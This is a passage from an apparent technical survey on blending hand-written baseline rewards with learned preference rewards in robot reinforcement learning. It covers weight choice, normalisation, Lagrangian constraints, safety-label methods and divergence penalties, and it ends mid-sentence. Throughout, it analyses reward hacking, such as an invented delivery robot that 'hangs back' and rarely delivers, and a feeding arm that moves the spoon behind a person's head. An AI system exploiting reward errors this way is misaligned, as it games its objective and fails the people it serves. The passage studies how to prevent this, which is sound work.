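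Starting from a trained policy also has drawbacks. A fully trained robot may take almost the same path on every run, which leaves people with nothing to compare. Designers can vary the starting positions, add randomness to the actions, or include trajectories from earlier in training. But if every trajectory still passes to the left of the group, comparing them can't reveal that people prefer the right. If the baseline is badly flawed, the pairs may be useless. In Pan and colleagues' traffic case, for example, people would spend much of their time comparing clips of cars parked on a ramp.

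Both the starting policy and the choice of pairs therefore matter. *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback* points to methods that look for informative pairs using ensembles of policies or unsupervised learning. Marta proposes combining unsupervised learning with uncertainty estimates to prioritize the most informative questions.

### Keeping the baseline as a separate term

Designers could retrain a reward model for the original task on the new comparisons instead of adding two rewards. Marta, Holk and colleagues (2025) show in *FLoRA* how this goes wrong with few comparisons. They started with a simulated robot arm that could already close a drawer, and used 200 scripted comparisons that favoured closing it from the right.

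After retraining on those comparisons, the reward model gave high reward only in a narrow region of states and actions. A policy trained on it learned to avoid the left side of the drawer but failed to close it. For example, the arm might push the table from the right instead. The paper calls this catastrophic reward forgetting. It fits the informal definition of reward hacking if the policy scores well on the retrained reward while failing at the task.

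Their remedy freezes the original weights and adds a small number of new ones. For a layer with weights ψ₀ and input c, the output becomes

$$h = \psi_0\,c + \psi_B\,\psi_A\,c$$

where ψ_A and ψ_B are thin matrices, and only these two learn from the new comparisons. ψ_B starts at zero, so the adapted reward model begins identical to the original. They used a rank of 16, which is the width of the thin matrices. A layer that turns 256 numbers into 256 others has 65,536 original weights, and the two matrices add 8,192. With so few adjustable numbers, a small set of comparisons is less likely to distort the whole reward.

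Marta and colleagues tested their method against three others on six simulated tasks and two real-robot tasks. One of the other methods retrained the whole reward model, another (SURF) also augmented the preference data, and the third retrained on the old and new data together. They report that their method's combined reward for the original task and the new style was on average 19.46% higher than that of the other methods. Their method often needed fewer than 100 preference comparisons. In the real-robot tasks, a four-legged robot learned to stay on one side of the person it followed, and a robot arm learned to close a drawer slowly.

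Scripted teachers supplied the labels, and about 10% of them were wrong in simulation. On the real-robot tasks, the researchers saw no difference when they answered the questions themselves, but they are not typical users.

These results support keeping the original reward intact, but they don't test a hand-written baseline, because the original reward was a neural network fitted to comparisons. The added matrices also act inside the network, so even with the old weights frozen, the final output can change in states that no comparison covered. In a weighted sum, preferences don't change the baseline term in any state, which makes it possible to prove a limit on how much baseline return the final policy can lose.

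### A bound on the loss of baseline return

Let π_B be a policy that maximises the baseline return B, and let π_w be one that maximises the weighted sum. Because π_w is the maximum, its sum is at least as high as that of π_B:

$$(1-w)\,B(\pi_w) + w\,P(\pi_w) \;\ge\; (1-w)\,B(\pi_B) + w\,P(\pi_B)$$

Moving the baseline terms to one side and the preference terms to the other, then dividing by 1 − w, gives

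$$B(\pi_B) - B(\pi_w) \;\le\; \frac{w}{1-w}\,\big[P(\pi_w) - P(\pi_B)\big]$$

The left side is the baseline return that the combined policy loses, and the bracket on the right is the preference return that it gains. With w = 0.25, the fraction is one third, so a policy that gains 6 in preference return can lose at most 2 in baseline return. The slight detour in the table gains 6 and loses 1. The weight of 0.2 in the VR study makes the fraction one quarter. At w = 0.5 the fraction is 1, and at w = 0.9 it is 9, which limits the baseline loss very little.

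The left side can't be negative, because no policy has a higher baseline return than π_B. The gain on the right can't be negative either, for any w strictly between 0 and 1. So adding the preference reward never produces a policy with a lower preference return than π_B.

The feeding arm gives some idea of how much protection this offers. In the most favourable case, the baseline equals the ground truth. Switching from the good policy to the one that goes behind the head would then lower the baseline return from 128.9 to −27.4, a loss of 156.3, and raise the preference return from 124 to 277, a gain of 153. The weighted sum therefore favours the bad policy only if w is above about 0.51. At w = 0.25, the good policy scores about 128 and the bad one about 49.

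Tien and colleagues did not run this experiment, and the calculation compares only two policies. An agent trained on the sum might find a third policy that exploits the preference reward while losing less baseline reward. Still, in this comparison, a preference reward that was disastrous by itself would have done no harm at a moderate weight.

### Where the protection ends

The proof assumes that training finds the maximum, which no algorithm for training neural networks guarantees. If the trained policy's weighted sum falls short of the maximum by ε, the limit on the loss of baseline return rises by ε/(1 − w). With w = 0.25 and a shortfall of 1.5, the limit in the earlier example rises from 2 to 4.

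The bound holds for any policy whose weighted sum is at least as high as that of π_B, even if the policy isn't optimal, because the derivation only compares π_w with π_B. Designers can therefore start from the baseline policy, estimate both policies' sums from test runs, and keep the baseline policy if the new one doesn't beat it. They also need a good baseline policy, since a small loss relative to a mediocre one can still leave them with a poor policy.

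The bound also grows with the gain in preference return, so it sets no fixed limit on the baseline loss. An agent that exploits an error in the preference reward may gain a lot. If it gains 300 at w = 0.25, the bound permits a baseline loss of 100. Designers can cap the loss by restricting the preference reward to a range such as 0 to 1 per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the preference return then lies between 0 and 100, so at w = 0.25 the baseline loss can't exceed about 33.

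The weight also means little until designers set the scale of the preference reward, which the comparisons do not fully determine. Doubling that reward at w = 0.25 has the same effect on training as raising w to 0.4. Designers often tune the weight by hand, which is one reason to consider fitting a correction to the baseline instead.

More seriously, the bound protects the baseline return, not the ground-truth reward. Suppose the navigation baseline scores only progress and collisions, and the preference reward wrongly favours passing close behind people, perhaps because the clips never showed anyone being startled. A robot can learn to do this without arriving later or hitting anyone, so its baseline return stays the same and it satisfies the bound, even though people in the hall are worse off.

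If the baseline is wrong, the inequality makes it harder for people to correct it through their preferences. The sum favours a policy that gives up an amount L of baseline return only if the preference return rises by more than L(1 − w)/w. At w = 0.25, the preference return must rise by more than three points for every point of baseline return lost. Suppose the baseline is the average-speed reward from the highway, and letting the cars merge lowers its return by 4. The cars stay parked on the ramp unless the preference return rises by more than 12, even if everyone who compared the clips wanted them to merge.

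## Choosing the weight

Suppose a delivery robot in a hospital corridor can behave in four ways, with the invented returns below. The baseline objective scores progress and collisions, and the preference reward is learned from people's comparisons of short clips. Each behaviour's weighted sum is (1 − w) times its baseline return plus w times its preference return. The last two columns show the values of w for which that sum is the highest of the four.

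| Behaviour | Baseline return | Preference return | Wins at | Wins if the preference reward triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct route | 10 | 0 | w below 0.25 | w below 0.1 |
| Polite detour | 8 | 6 | 0.25 to 0.7 | 0.1 to about 0.44 |
| Hanging back | 1 | 9 | w above 0.7 | w above about 0.44 |
| Slow, wide detour | 5 | 7 | never | never |

The robot that hangs back waits at the far end of the corridor whenever it detects anyone, so it hardly ever delivers. It exploits an error in the preference reward. People preferred clips in which the robot kept its distance, but the clips were too short to show a robot failing to arrive.

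The designers want the polite detour, and any weight between 0.25 and 0.7 produces it. The slow detour never scores highest, although no other behaviour beats it on both returns. It comes closest at w = 0.7, where it scores 6.4 and the two behaviours tied for the highest score get 6.6.

Tripling every preference reward leaves its ranking of the four behaviours unchanged, but changes the range of weights over which each behaviour wins. At w = 0.5, the polite detour previously beat hanging back by 7 to 5, but now loses by 13 to 14. In general, multiplying the preference reward by k has the same effect as multiplying the ratio w/(1 − w) by k. At w = 0.5, tripling the preference reward raises this ratio from 1 to 3, which is equivalent to using a weight of 0.75 with the original rewards. Designers therefore have to fix the scale of both rewards before a weight means anything.

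### Fixing the scale first

Normalising a reward means dividing it by some measure of its typical size. One option is the spread of its values from step to step. Ibarz and colleagues, for example, rescaled their learned reward to a fixed standard deviation. But policies are compared by their total reward, and a reward that is small at every step but always has the same sign can add up to more than one that swings widely around zero.

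Another option is to give the rewards the same range. *Demonstration-Enhanced Adaptive Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (de Heuvel, Sethuraman and Bennewitz, 2024) gives each of its three adjustable rewards a range of −10 to 0 per step. This limits how much reward any exploit can gain in one step. But if a learned reward nearly always falls between −6 and −5, it has much less influence than its weight suggests.

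*MORAL* (Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues, 2022) measured a reward's size by return instead. It fitted rewards to demonstrations by several experts, then divided each reward by the return that a policy imitating that expert earned on it. For the delivery robot, one could divide the baseline by 10 and the preference reward by 9, the best return on each. The polite detour then wins for weights from about 0.23 to 0.68. If the preference reward triples, its divisor also triples, so this range doesn't change.

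Dividing a preference reward by its best return needs some care, because people's choices don't determine what constant the fitted reward adds at each step. A constant that lowered every return by 8.9 would reduce the best one from 9.0 to 0.1, and dividing by 0.1 would make the reward ninety times larger than intended. It is safer to divide by the difference between two policies' returns, such as those of the policy trained on preferences alone and the policy trained on the baseline alone. The constant cancels out of this difference if all runs have the same length. Otherwise, it also changes behaviour, because a positive constant gives the robot extra reward for each step it delays finishing.

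Designers also need to repeat the normalisation whenever they refit the preference reward, because more comparisons, or more consistent ones, can increase its scale even when people's preferences stay the same. Peschl and colleagues point out that a changing reward model is hard to combine with a fixed, hand-written reward.

The real weight of the preference reward also depends on which trajectories designers use to measure its scale. If they use the current policy's own runs, the spread of the reward shrinks as the policy's behaviour becomes less varied, and dividing by this smaller number raises the weight. A fixed set of saved trajectories avoids this but may not contain the new behaviour on which the preference reward is largest. A reasonable compromise is to normalise on the saved set, track how much of the current policy's return comes from each term, and watch the robot if the preference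 share suddenly jumps.

### A sweep judged by people

Once the scale is fixed, the most direct way to choose a weight is to train a policy at each of several weights, show people the results and keep the policy they prefer. The balance between the two objectives depends on the ratio w/(1 − w), so it makes sense to space the weights by that ratio. The weights 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 have ratios of 1/9, 1/3, 1, 3 and 9.

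With the original returns, this sweep would produce the direct route at 0.1, a tie between the direct route and the polite detour at 0.25, the polite detour at 0.5, and hanging back at 0.75 and 0.9. People who watched a whole run would see that the robot that hangs back never delivers. Its high preference return wouldn't affect their judgment, because they would be judging the trained policy and not the reward. They would have to watch complete runs, because short clips caused the original error and would hide it again.

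Peschl and colleagues ran a sweep of reward weights to compare with their own method, using a small grid world where an agent had to divide its time between fighting a fire and rescuing people. They scored the policies by rescues and firefighting, not by human judgment. Beyond a certain weight on the hand-written firefighting reward, all the policies were the same trivial one. Evenly spaced weights can therefore waste training runs in ranges where behaviour stays the same and skip the weight at which it changes.

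The main drawback is the amount of training required. Policies trained at the same weight can differ a lot, as they did in the drone study, so each weight needs several runs. Testing five weights with three runs each means training fifteen policies, and designers may have to repeat some of that training if they refit the preference reward. This may be quite practical for a simulated robot, but probably not for a policy that takes weeks to train.

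### Inferring the weight from comparisons

People's comparisons can also set the weight during a single training run. Peschl and colleagues do this as follows:

1. They fit one reward to each expert's demonstrations, and add the hand-written reward to the list.
2. They start with all non-negative weights up to a fixed overall size equally likely, and train the agent on the average weights.
3. They choose two recent trajectories about which the candidate weights disagree as evenly as possible, and ask which is better.
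4. They use Bayes' rule to update the probability of each candidate, reset the reward to the new average and continue training.

The update uses the Bradley-Terry model, with the weighted sum as the reward. Suppose the delivery robot has two candidate weights, 0.1 and 0.5, that seem equally likely at first, and a person prefers the polite detour to the direct route. At w = 0.5, the detour's sum is higher by 2, so the model's probability of this answer is 0.88. At w = 0.1, the detour's sum is lower by 1.2, so the probability is 0.23. After this answer, 0.5 is nearly four times as likely as 0.1.

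If both rewards were ten times larger, the same answer would make a weight of 0.5 more than 100,000 times as likely, and one mistaken answer could practically rule out the right weight. This is why Peschl and colleagues normalise their rewards even though they learn the weights.

In the fire task, the agent rescued an average of 5.76 of 6 people after 25 answers and scored 40.1 for firefighting. The method of Christiano and colleagues, with 1,000 answers, rescued 5.62 people but scored only 12.3 for firefighting. That comparison mostly shows the value of prior information, since their method had neither the demonstrations nor the hand-written reward. A more informative result is that 10 answers were enough to find a weighting with which the agent consistently rescued everyone, though it spent less time on the fire. A script gave all the answers, favoring more rescues and breaking ties by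 firefighting.

Real people would answer less consistently. Peschl and colleagues replaced some of the answers with random ones in a larger task, where an agent delivers packages, helps people and cleans. Making 10% of the answers random clearly worsened the match between the agent's behaviour and the requested priorities, while adding more noise did less further harm. The choice of questions mattered more than the noise. With 30% random answers, the questions their method chose still did slightly better than randomly chosen questions with perfect answers.

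The delivery task also had vases that broke if the agent stepped on them. The hand-written delivery reward did not account for vases, and the more weight the agent put on it, the more vases it broke. A higher baseline weight protects what the baseline measures but gives less protection to anything that only the learned rewards measure.

In a further test, the researchers left out the hand-written reward and combined two rewards learned from demonstrators who both avoided vases. They then gave 25 answers that favoured breaking more vases. Breakages still fell during training, because both rewards discouraged them and the weights couldn't be negative. So inferring only the weights limits the effect of bad answers only when every reward in the mix correctly discourages the unwanted behaviour, and an exploitable preference reward doesn't meet that condition.

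That can go wrong with the delivery robot. Suppose w is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the first five questions all compare the direct route with the polite detour. If people choose the detour all five times, the average weight rises to about 0.73, and at that weight hanging back scores highest. But people only wanted more politeness than the direct route offered, and their answers fit w = 0.9 as well as w = 0.6, or slightly better. Because the questions are drawn from the robot's recent behaviour, people would soon see it hanging back, and rejecting that would bring the weight back down. This correction works only if the questions continue and people can see the fault.

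Designers who apply this to a preference reward should also set aside separate comparisons for choosing the weight w. Reusing the comparisons the reward was fitted to would make it look more trustworthy than it is and bias w upwards.

*Fast Adaptation of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Navigation Skills to Human Preference*, from Naver Labs, does not assume that people judge behaviour by the weighted sum. The researchers trained one navigation policy that takes seven settings as inputs. Three concern the reward, such as the penalty for a collision or emergency stop, and four limit speed and acceleration. They then trained a second network to predict how much people would like the behaviour that each combination of settings produces. They used this network's uncertainty to help choose the next questions, so that promising but little-tested settings came up more often.

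This approach could find a single weight w in the same way, by fitting a curve of how much people like the resulting behaviour. For the delivery robot, the curve would be low below 0.25, high between 0.25 and 0.7, and low above 0.7. An exploit would lower the curve at the weights that produce it, even if its preference reward was high.

Five people answered 100 questions about robots delivering drinks in a simulated café. They then preferred the chosen settings in 27 of 30 further comparisons in simulation and 28 of 30 with a real robot in a real café. The alternatives were random settings, which are easy to beat. The participants were three robotics researchers and two user-experience designers, who had agreed beforehand on what a good robot should do. The study shows that 100 answers can be enough to find settings that the people who gave them like. It didn't include a learned preference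 reward, so it doesn't show whether the procedure would avoid exploiting one.

### Adjusting the weight while the robot is in use

If a policy takes the weight as an input, designers can change the weight without retraining. They vary it during training so that the policy learns how to behave at each value. Covering many settings with one network can reduce performance somewhat. The Naver Labs researchers compared their policy with policies trained for one setting each, and theirs scored higher in 12 of 27 cases.

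De Heuvel and colleagues let users adjust how a robot drives past a person. The robot's core reward, for approaching the goal and avoiding collisions, always has a weight of 1. The user divides another unit of weight among keeping away from the person, arriving quickly and imitating a demonstrated path.

The robot reached its goal without a collision in all 3,300 simulated runs, 100 at each of 33 settings. This result seems to depend heavily on the training method, which estimates the future return on each objective separately and reuses past experience under different weights. A standard algorithm that received the weights as extra inputs had a success rate of 45% in one version and 55% in another.

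Fixing the core weight at 1 only protects safety if the core reward is large enough. The robot decides five times a second, so a typical 17-second trip at the highest weight on speed takes about 87 steps and accumulates about 870 in time penalties. A collision carries a penalty of 1,000 and also forfeits the remaining reward for reaching the goal, so crashing to save time would lower the robot's total reward. But a robot stuck for the full 300 steps would lose 3,000, and by this arithmetic it would get a higher total by crashing early. That never happened in the tests, but designers who let users set weights should make the same calculation for the longest run they allow.

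The settings changed the robot's behaviour. With the highest weight on distance, its closest distance to the person averaged 1.18 metres, compared with 0.64 metres for a policy trained on the core reward alone. It kept this distance partly by driving closer to other obstacles. The policy also worked on two real robots without collisions, but it followed the demonstrated path less well when the person was walking, a situation that training hadn't included.

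The study doesn't test whether people liked the results. The researchers designed the demonstrated path and fitted its reward to artificial comparisons, which ranked copies of the path with less random noise above copies with more. So the experiments are good evidence that a weight can work as a control, but not that users will set it well. If one of the adjustable terms were a preference reward like the delivery robot's, a user could turn the control past 0.7 and trigger the exploit. Designers should test the control's whole range and cap it below any setting that fails.

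*Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (Sethuraman, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent system in which the user no longer sets the weights directly. A vision-language model, which interprets images and text together, describes the robot's surroundings. A language model turns people's comments into rules that the robot stores, and another module combines the rules with the description to set the weights of a policy trained in advance. For instance, if someone said that the robot should keep further away in waiting rooms, the weight on distance would rise whenever the robot entered one.

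The abstract reports a user study and trials with real robots, and says the system reliably captured what users meant, but it gives no figures. Stored rules are useful because a person can read and correct them. The system can still misread a scene and choose the wrong weights, so limits on their range matter at least as much here as with a manual control.

### Changing the weight during training

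Designers can also start with the baseline and raise the weight on preferences as training goes on. Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Online-to-Offline RL for Agent Alignment*, do this for game-playing agents that already score highly on the environment's own reward. They call the method ALIGN-GAP. It first fits a reward model to prefer recordings of a target style of play over the agent's own play. The agent then trains on

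$$R = (1-\alpha)\,r_{\text{env}} + \alpha\,R_{\text{cal}}$$

where α is the weight. In the linear version, α is the fraction of training completed, so it rises steadily from 0 to 1.

R_cal is the reward model's score for the agent's behaviour minus its score for what the original agent would have done in the same states. Suppose the model scores the original actions 4 and some new actions 6. Keeping the original actions then earns an R_cal of 0 and switching earns 2, so the agent gets no credit for what it could already do.

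The gradual change is meant to prevent unlearning. When Liu and colleagues switched abruptly to the learned reward, performance dropped at first, probably because the agent's estimates of future return were still based on the old reward. They also prove a bound using a standard distance between reward functions. Averaged over a linear schedule, the blended reward is at most two thirds as far from the environment reward as the learned reward is. The proof assumes that both rewards have the same variance, so normalisation matters here too. The bound applies to the average over the schedule, and by the end the agent is trained on the learned reward alone.

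Liu and colleagues report better alignment than other fine-tuning methods on 17 of 21 tasks. That figure matches the number of tasks on which their agent's environment reward score came closest to that of the target data. Closeness in score is a weak measure of preference, and they concede that an agent can match the score without matching the style.

The 12 simulated locomotion tasks, where a hidden reward defined each target style, are a better test. Judged by that reward, ALIGN-GAP came closest to the target on 10 tasks and beat the version without a gradual schedule on all 12. The exact shape of the schedule made little difference on the four tasks used to compare a linear rise with one that was much faster early on.

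The locomotion targets came from agents trained on reweighted versions of the environment reward, not from people. One version, for example, counted forward movement ten times as much. For the Atari games, the researchers sorted episodes from an existing replay dataset into styles. They did not measure reward hacking in either set of tasks.

The final weight carries the main risk, because the previous section's bound on lost baseline return contains the factor w/(1 − w), which grows without limit as w approaches 1. On a linear schedule, the delivery robot's best option would be the direct route for the first quarter of training, the polite detour until 70% of the way through, and hanging back after that. On the faster schedule, α = 1 − exp(−5t) with t the fraction of training completed, α would pass 0.7, where hanging back becomes the best option, at 24%.

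Dropping the baseline made sense for Liu and colleagues because some of their target styles scored very badly on it. One had a return of 2, compared with 103 for the original agent. The baseline was there to teach basic skills, and keeping it would have blocked the change of style. When the baseline is supposed to limit the preference reward, the schedule should stop at a chosen weight, such as 0.5 for the delivery robot. Designers can either choose that final weight themselves or specify a minimum baseline return and let a Lagrange multiplier set the weight automatically. They should also check for hidden weights elsewhere in the method, such as a bound on a learned correction or a penalty that decays during training.

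### Lowering the weight where the preference reward is uncertain

All of these methods apply the same weight in every situation at any given moment, although a preference reward is much more reliable in some than in others. It would make sense to rely on it less where it is close to guesswork, but there is little evidence for this.

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, reduces the estimated value of an action when that estimate is uncertain:

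$$J(s,a) = \frac{\mu(s,a)}{1 + \lambda\,(\alpha\,\sigma_m + \beta\,\sigma_h)}$$

Here μ is the average value that several networks predict for action a in state s, σ_m is the spread of their predictions, and σ_h is the spread of the scores that human annotators give. The constants λ, α and β set how much this uncertainty lowers the estimate. With λ = 5, α = β = 0.5, σ_m = 0.4 and σ_h = 1.6, the denominator is 6, so an estimated value of 8 is reduced to about 1.3.

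In a grid world with traps that offered a tempting but false reward, this agent visited the traps 93.6% less often than a standard algorithm did. The test favoured the agent, because the annotators were three programs and Singha wrote one of them to give erratic scores at the traps, which raised the uncertainty there. The agent also didn't do the task well, even though it avoided the traps. In a smaller version, its true return averaged −4.0, which was better than ordinary Q-learning's −19.8 but still negative.

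The formula can wrongly favor uncertain actions when values are negative. Dividing a negative value by 6 brings it closer to zero, so an uncertain action worth −6 counts as −1 and scores higher than a certain one worth −2. Singha proves that uncertainty lowers the score only for positive values. This matters for robots because many of their rewards consist mainly of penalties.

The method also discounts the whole reward and has no separate baseline objective. In a combined reward, discounting only the preference term would make more sense, because the baseline would then have more influence where the preference reward is uncertain. Suppose the delivery robot's preference reward for hanging back were uncertain, and a discount cut that return from 9 to 3. The polite detour would then have higher baseline and preference returns than hanging back, and the highest combined return from w = 0.25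 to 0.75. Above that, the slow, wide detour would have the highest combined return, so no weight would produce the exploit. Designers would first have to shift the preference reward so that zero stands for ordinary behaviour, or the problem with negative values would return. Singha did not test this version.

Even then, disagreement between networks reveals only some errors, because networks fitted to the same comparisons can make the same mistake. For example, several reward models fitted to the feeding arm's data might well all have scored moving the spoon behind the person's head as an improvement. The discount would then barely reduce the exploit's reward.

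## Using a constraint or a penalty in place of a weight

A weight sets an exchange rate between baseline return and preference return. The designers of the hospital robot may have no opinion about that rate, but they probably know how reliably the robot has to deliver. *Residual Reward Models* criticises an earlier combination of the two rewards because designers have to tune its weights by hand. With a constraint, they instead choose a floor b for the baseline return, and the robot maximises the preference return among policies that meet it:

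$$\max_\pi P(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad B(\pi)\ge b$$

The general form of this problem is the constrained Markov decision process. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) defines this as a problem in which an agent maximises a reward while keeping its long-term accumulated costs within limits. A floor on baseline return fits this form if each step's cost is the negative of its baseline reward.

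A floor protects the baseline return more firmly than a weight does. With a weighted sum, the possible loss of baseline return grows with the preference return that the robot gains. With a floor, the loss can't exceed the gap between the best achievable baseline return and b, even if the preference reward is seriously wrong. The scale of the preference reward also doesn't matter, because tripling it changes neither the ranking of the policies nor which of them meet the floor. The drawback is that the robot has no incentive to keep baseline return above the floor, so it will give up that excess for the smallest gain in preference return.

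### How the multiplier finds a weight

The usual way to train under a constraint is to add a multiplier ν, which acts as a price for each unit of shortfall. The result is the Lagrangian:

$$L(\pi,\nu)=P(\pi)+\nu\,\big(B(\pi)-b\big),\qquad \nu\ge 0$$

Training alternates between two steps.

1. The agent trains to raise L while ν stays fixed.
2. The algorithm estimates B(π) from test runs and updates the multiplier, with a small step size η:

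$$\nu\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\nu-\eta\,(B(\pi)-b)\big)$$

The multiplier ν rises while the robot is below the floor and falls while the robot is above it. For any fixed ν, maximising L is the same as maximising the weighted sum with w = 1/(1 + ν), so this method adjusts the weight automatically.

With a floor of 5 on the baseline return, the delivery robot's best single behaviour is the slow, wide detour. It has a baseline return of exactly 5 and a preference return of 7, against 6 for the polite detour. Hanging back has a preference return of 9, but its baseline return of 1 falls below the floor. The multiplier method can't find the slow detour, because no weight gives it the highest weighted sum.

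With η = 0.1 and ν starting at 0, the robot at first hangs back and falls 4 short of the floor, so ν rises to 0.4. Hanging back still scores highest, so ν rises again to 0.8. Now the polite detour scores highest, with a surplus of 3, and ν falls to 0.5. From there the robot keeps switching, hanging back in three of every seven updates and taking the polite detour in the other four. A robot that mixes the two behaviours across episodes in that proportion has an average baseline return of 5, which meets the floor, and an average preference return of about 7.29, which is higher than the slow detour's 7.

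Designers who keep only the last policy could therefore end up with one that always hangs back. They should check whether it meets the floor, or save several policies and choose among them. They should also watch for a multiplier that keeps rising. With a floor of 11, which none of the four behaviours can reach, ν would grow without limit and the robot would end up training almost entirely on the baseline.

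### When an average is not good enough

A floor on the average is reasonable for something like energy use, where a good run makes up for a bad one, but not for medicine deliveries, where one patient's prompt delivery doesn't help another whose medicine never came. An average can also hide poor performance in one type of situation, such as when a robot delivers well in empty corridors but hardly ever delivers in busy ones. Designers can prevent this by setting a separate floor for each type of situation.

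To protect individual runs, they can subtract a penalty for each run's shortfall before averaging. With a penalty of 1 per unit below 5, hanging back scores 9 − 4 = 5, the polite detour scores 6 and the slow detour scores 7. Mixing behaviours no longer helps, because good runs can't cancel the penalties on bad ones. But this makes training harder, because the robot needs to know its running total and may only receive the penalty at the end of the run.

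Another option is to raise the floor to 8, which makes the polite detour the best choice even if the robot is allowed to mix behaviours. With any floor on the average return between 1 and 8, the robot does better by hanging back some of the time. Laidlaw and colleagues object that constrained training only moves the difficulty from designing a reward to specifying constraints. That seems right here, since nobody can choose between 5 and 8 without watching how robots with those returns behave.

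### Safety labels as the constraint

Two methods presented at AAMAS 2026, a conference on autonomous agents, are close to this arrangement, although neither sets a minimum for a hand-written baseline return. Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2025), in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, treat people's preferences as the objective and safety as the constraint. Their method, PreSa, uses a fixed dataset of trajectory segments. People compare pairs of segments by how well the agent does the task, and separately label each segment safe or unsafe.

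PreSa doesn't fit a reward first. It scores a segment by how much more likely the new policy is than a reference policy to take the recorded actions:

$$\text{score}(\sigma)=\sum_t \gamma^t \log\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

Training multiplies these scores by a constant and uses them in place of reward sums in the Bradley-Terry model, which makes the policy more likely to act as it does in the preferred segments. For the constraint, PreSa subtracts the average score from a segment's score and converts the difference into a probability that the segment is safe. For a segment 2 points above average, this probability is 0.88, so the correct label has a probability of 0.88 if the segment is safe and 0.12 if it is unsafe. The average probability of the correct label must be at least δ, which a multiplier enforces as above.

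Gong and colleagues first write the constraint for each segment separately, but they train on the average over the dataset, so many good segments can offset a few badly misjudged ones. They also prove that safety scores on a large dataset will be close to those on new segments, but the proof assumes that the new segments come from the same distribution as the old ones. A trained policy may well produce segments from a different distribution.

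The PreSa experiments used a benchmark of simulated robots and cars, with preferences and safety labels that a script derived from the true rewards and costs. In the table below, the first figure is average normalised reward and the second is average normalised cost, where a cost below 1 counts as safe. The first comparison method fits models of reward and cost and then trains under a constraint. The second imitates whole runs that are safe according to the true costs, which PreSa isn't given.

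| Simulator | PreSa | Reward and cost models | Imitating safe runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyGym | 0.22 / 0.78 | 0.24 / 1.50 | 0.27 / 0.63 |
| BulletGym | 0.28 / 0.29 | 0.53 / 1.71 | 0.41 / 0.86 |
| MetaDrive | 0.27 / 0.44 | 0.39 / 1.28 | 0.20 / 1.20 |

PreSa kept the average cost below the limit in all three simulators, though it earned less reward than the method with separate models. In SafetyGym, plain imitation earned more reward than PreSa and had a lower cost. PreSa also exceeded the limit on three of the ten SafetyGym tasks that the paper reports separately.

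The threshold δ controlled safety. On a task where a drone flies in a circle, raising δ from 0.55 to 0.95 cut the cost from 2.21 to 0.72 and the reward only from 0.60 to 0.54. But at δ = 0.85 the cost was still 1.13. A designer couldn't have worked out from the definition of δ that 0.95 was needed, so δ needs tuning much as a weight does.

Gong and colleagues also collected labels from people for two simulated driving tasks. Evaluators who didn't know which method had produced each run judged 85% of PreSa's runs safe, compared with 77% for a policy trained on a single overall preference covering both safety and task performance. The test was small, but it gives some support to asking about safety separately.

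### Adding safety to an existing policy

*PREFINE* (Verma, Kulur and colleagues, 2026) starts with a policy that earns a high reward but breaks safety limits. This resembles starting from a policy trained on a baseline objective, except that the starting policy comes from imitating high-reward runs. The aim is to bring the expected cost below a limit while keeping the expected reward the same.

The method needs only 100 safe runs with high reward and 20 unsafe ones. At each state in a safe run, it treats the recorded action as better than one sampled from the current policy, and in an unsafe run it does the reverse. These labels can be wrong, because a sampled action isn't always more dangerous than the recorded one. Training raises the probability of the better action relative to the worse one, measured against the original policy. A second term, with weight λ, trains the policy to imitate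 the safe runs so that it can still do the task. When Verma and colleagues removed this term, return fell sharply within the first 10,000 training steps.

They report over 60% fewer constraint violations and catastrophic failures "while maintaining original reward behavior". Their results on 12 simulated tasks support the claim about safety better than the claim about reward. Average normalised cost fell from 5.65 to 0.36, and only one task stayed above the limit of 1. But reward fell on 11 of the 12 tasks, from an average of 0.87 to 0.65. On one task, where a ball has to run forward, reward fell from 0.95 to 0.41.

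Some of that loss may be unavoidable, because a robot that earns reward for speed has to give up some of that reward to obey a speed limit. On 9 of the tasks, PREFINE earned the most reward of the methods that stayed within the cost limit. But PREFINE doesn't enforce a minimum reward. The weight λ only makes a large loss less likely, so designers who need a minimum have to measure the reward afterwards and reject policies that fall below it. Neither this study nor the one by Gong and colleagues tested whether a policy exploited errors in a learned reward.

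### Penalising departures from known behaviour

A floor on baseline return doesn't help with anything the baseline leaves out. If designers already have a policy whose behaviour they accept, they can instead penalise the new policy for departing from it, which also discourages unfamiliar behaviour that no reward term describes.

The easiest version measures how differently the two policies would act at each state the new policy visits. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that this isn't enough in long tasks, because small differences in action add up. In their insulin simulator, a policy that usually gives only slightly less insulin than the reference policy can look close to it, yet over time the patient's blood sugar moves far outside the healthy range.

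They prove that for almost any penalty on differences in action, and any positive correlation between the training reward and the ground truth, there is an environment where some policy improves the penalised reward but does worse than the reference policy by the ground truth. In their construction, an agent that leaves a good state can never return. If the reference policy leaves with a probability of 1% per step and the harmful policy with 2%, their actions hardly differ, but with a discount factor of 0.99 the harmful policy spends about a third less discounted time in the good state.

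They therefore compare occupancy measures. The occupancy measure μ gives the discounted share of time that a policy spends in each state taking each action. The difference between two of them is the χ² divergence:

$$\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_{\text{ref}})=\sum_{s,a}\frac{\big(\mu_\pi(s,a)-\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)\big)^2}{\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)}$$

Dividing by the reference policy's share makes the divergence large when the new policy often does something the reference policy rarely does. If the delivery robot's reference policy spends 10% of its time standing well clear of people, the divergence is about 0.11 when the new policy spends 20% of its time there and about 7.1 when it spends 90%.

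The more common KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two shares. If the new policy visits a state 100 times as often as the reference policy, that state's term in the average is about 4.6, compared with about 100 in χ². A KL penalty of the same strength therefore allows a robot more strange behaviour.

### A guarantee against reward hacking

Let r be the correlation between the training reward R̃ and the ground truth R over the states and actions that the reference policy visits, and let σ be the standard deviation of each reward there. J is now the discounted average reward per step. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

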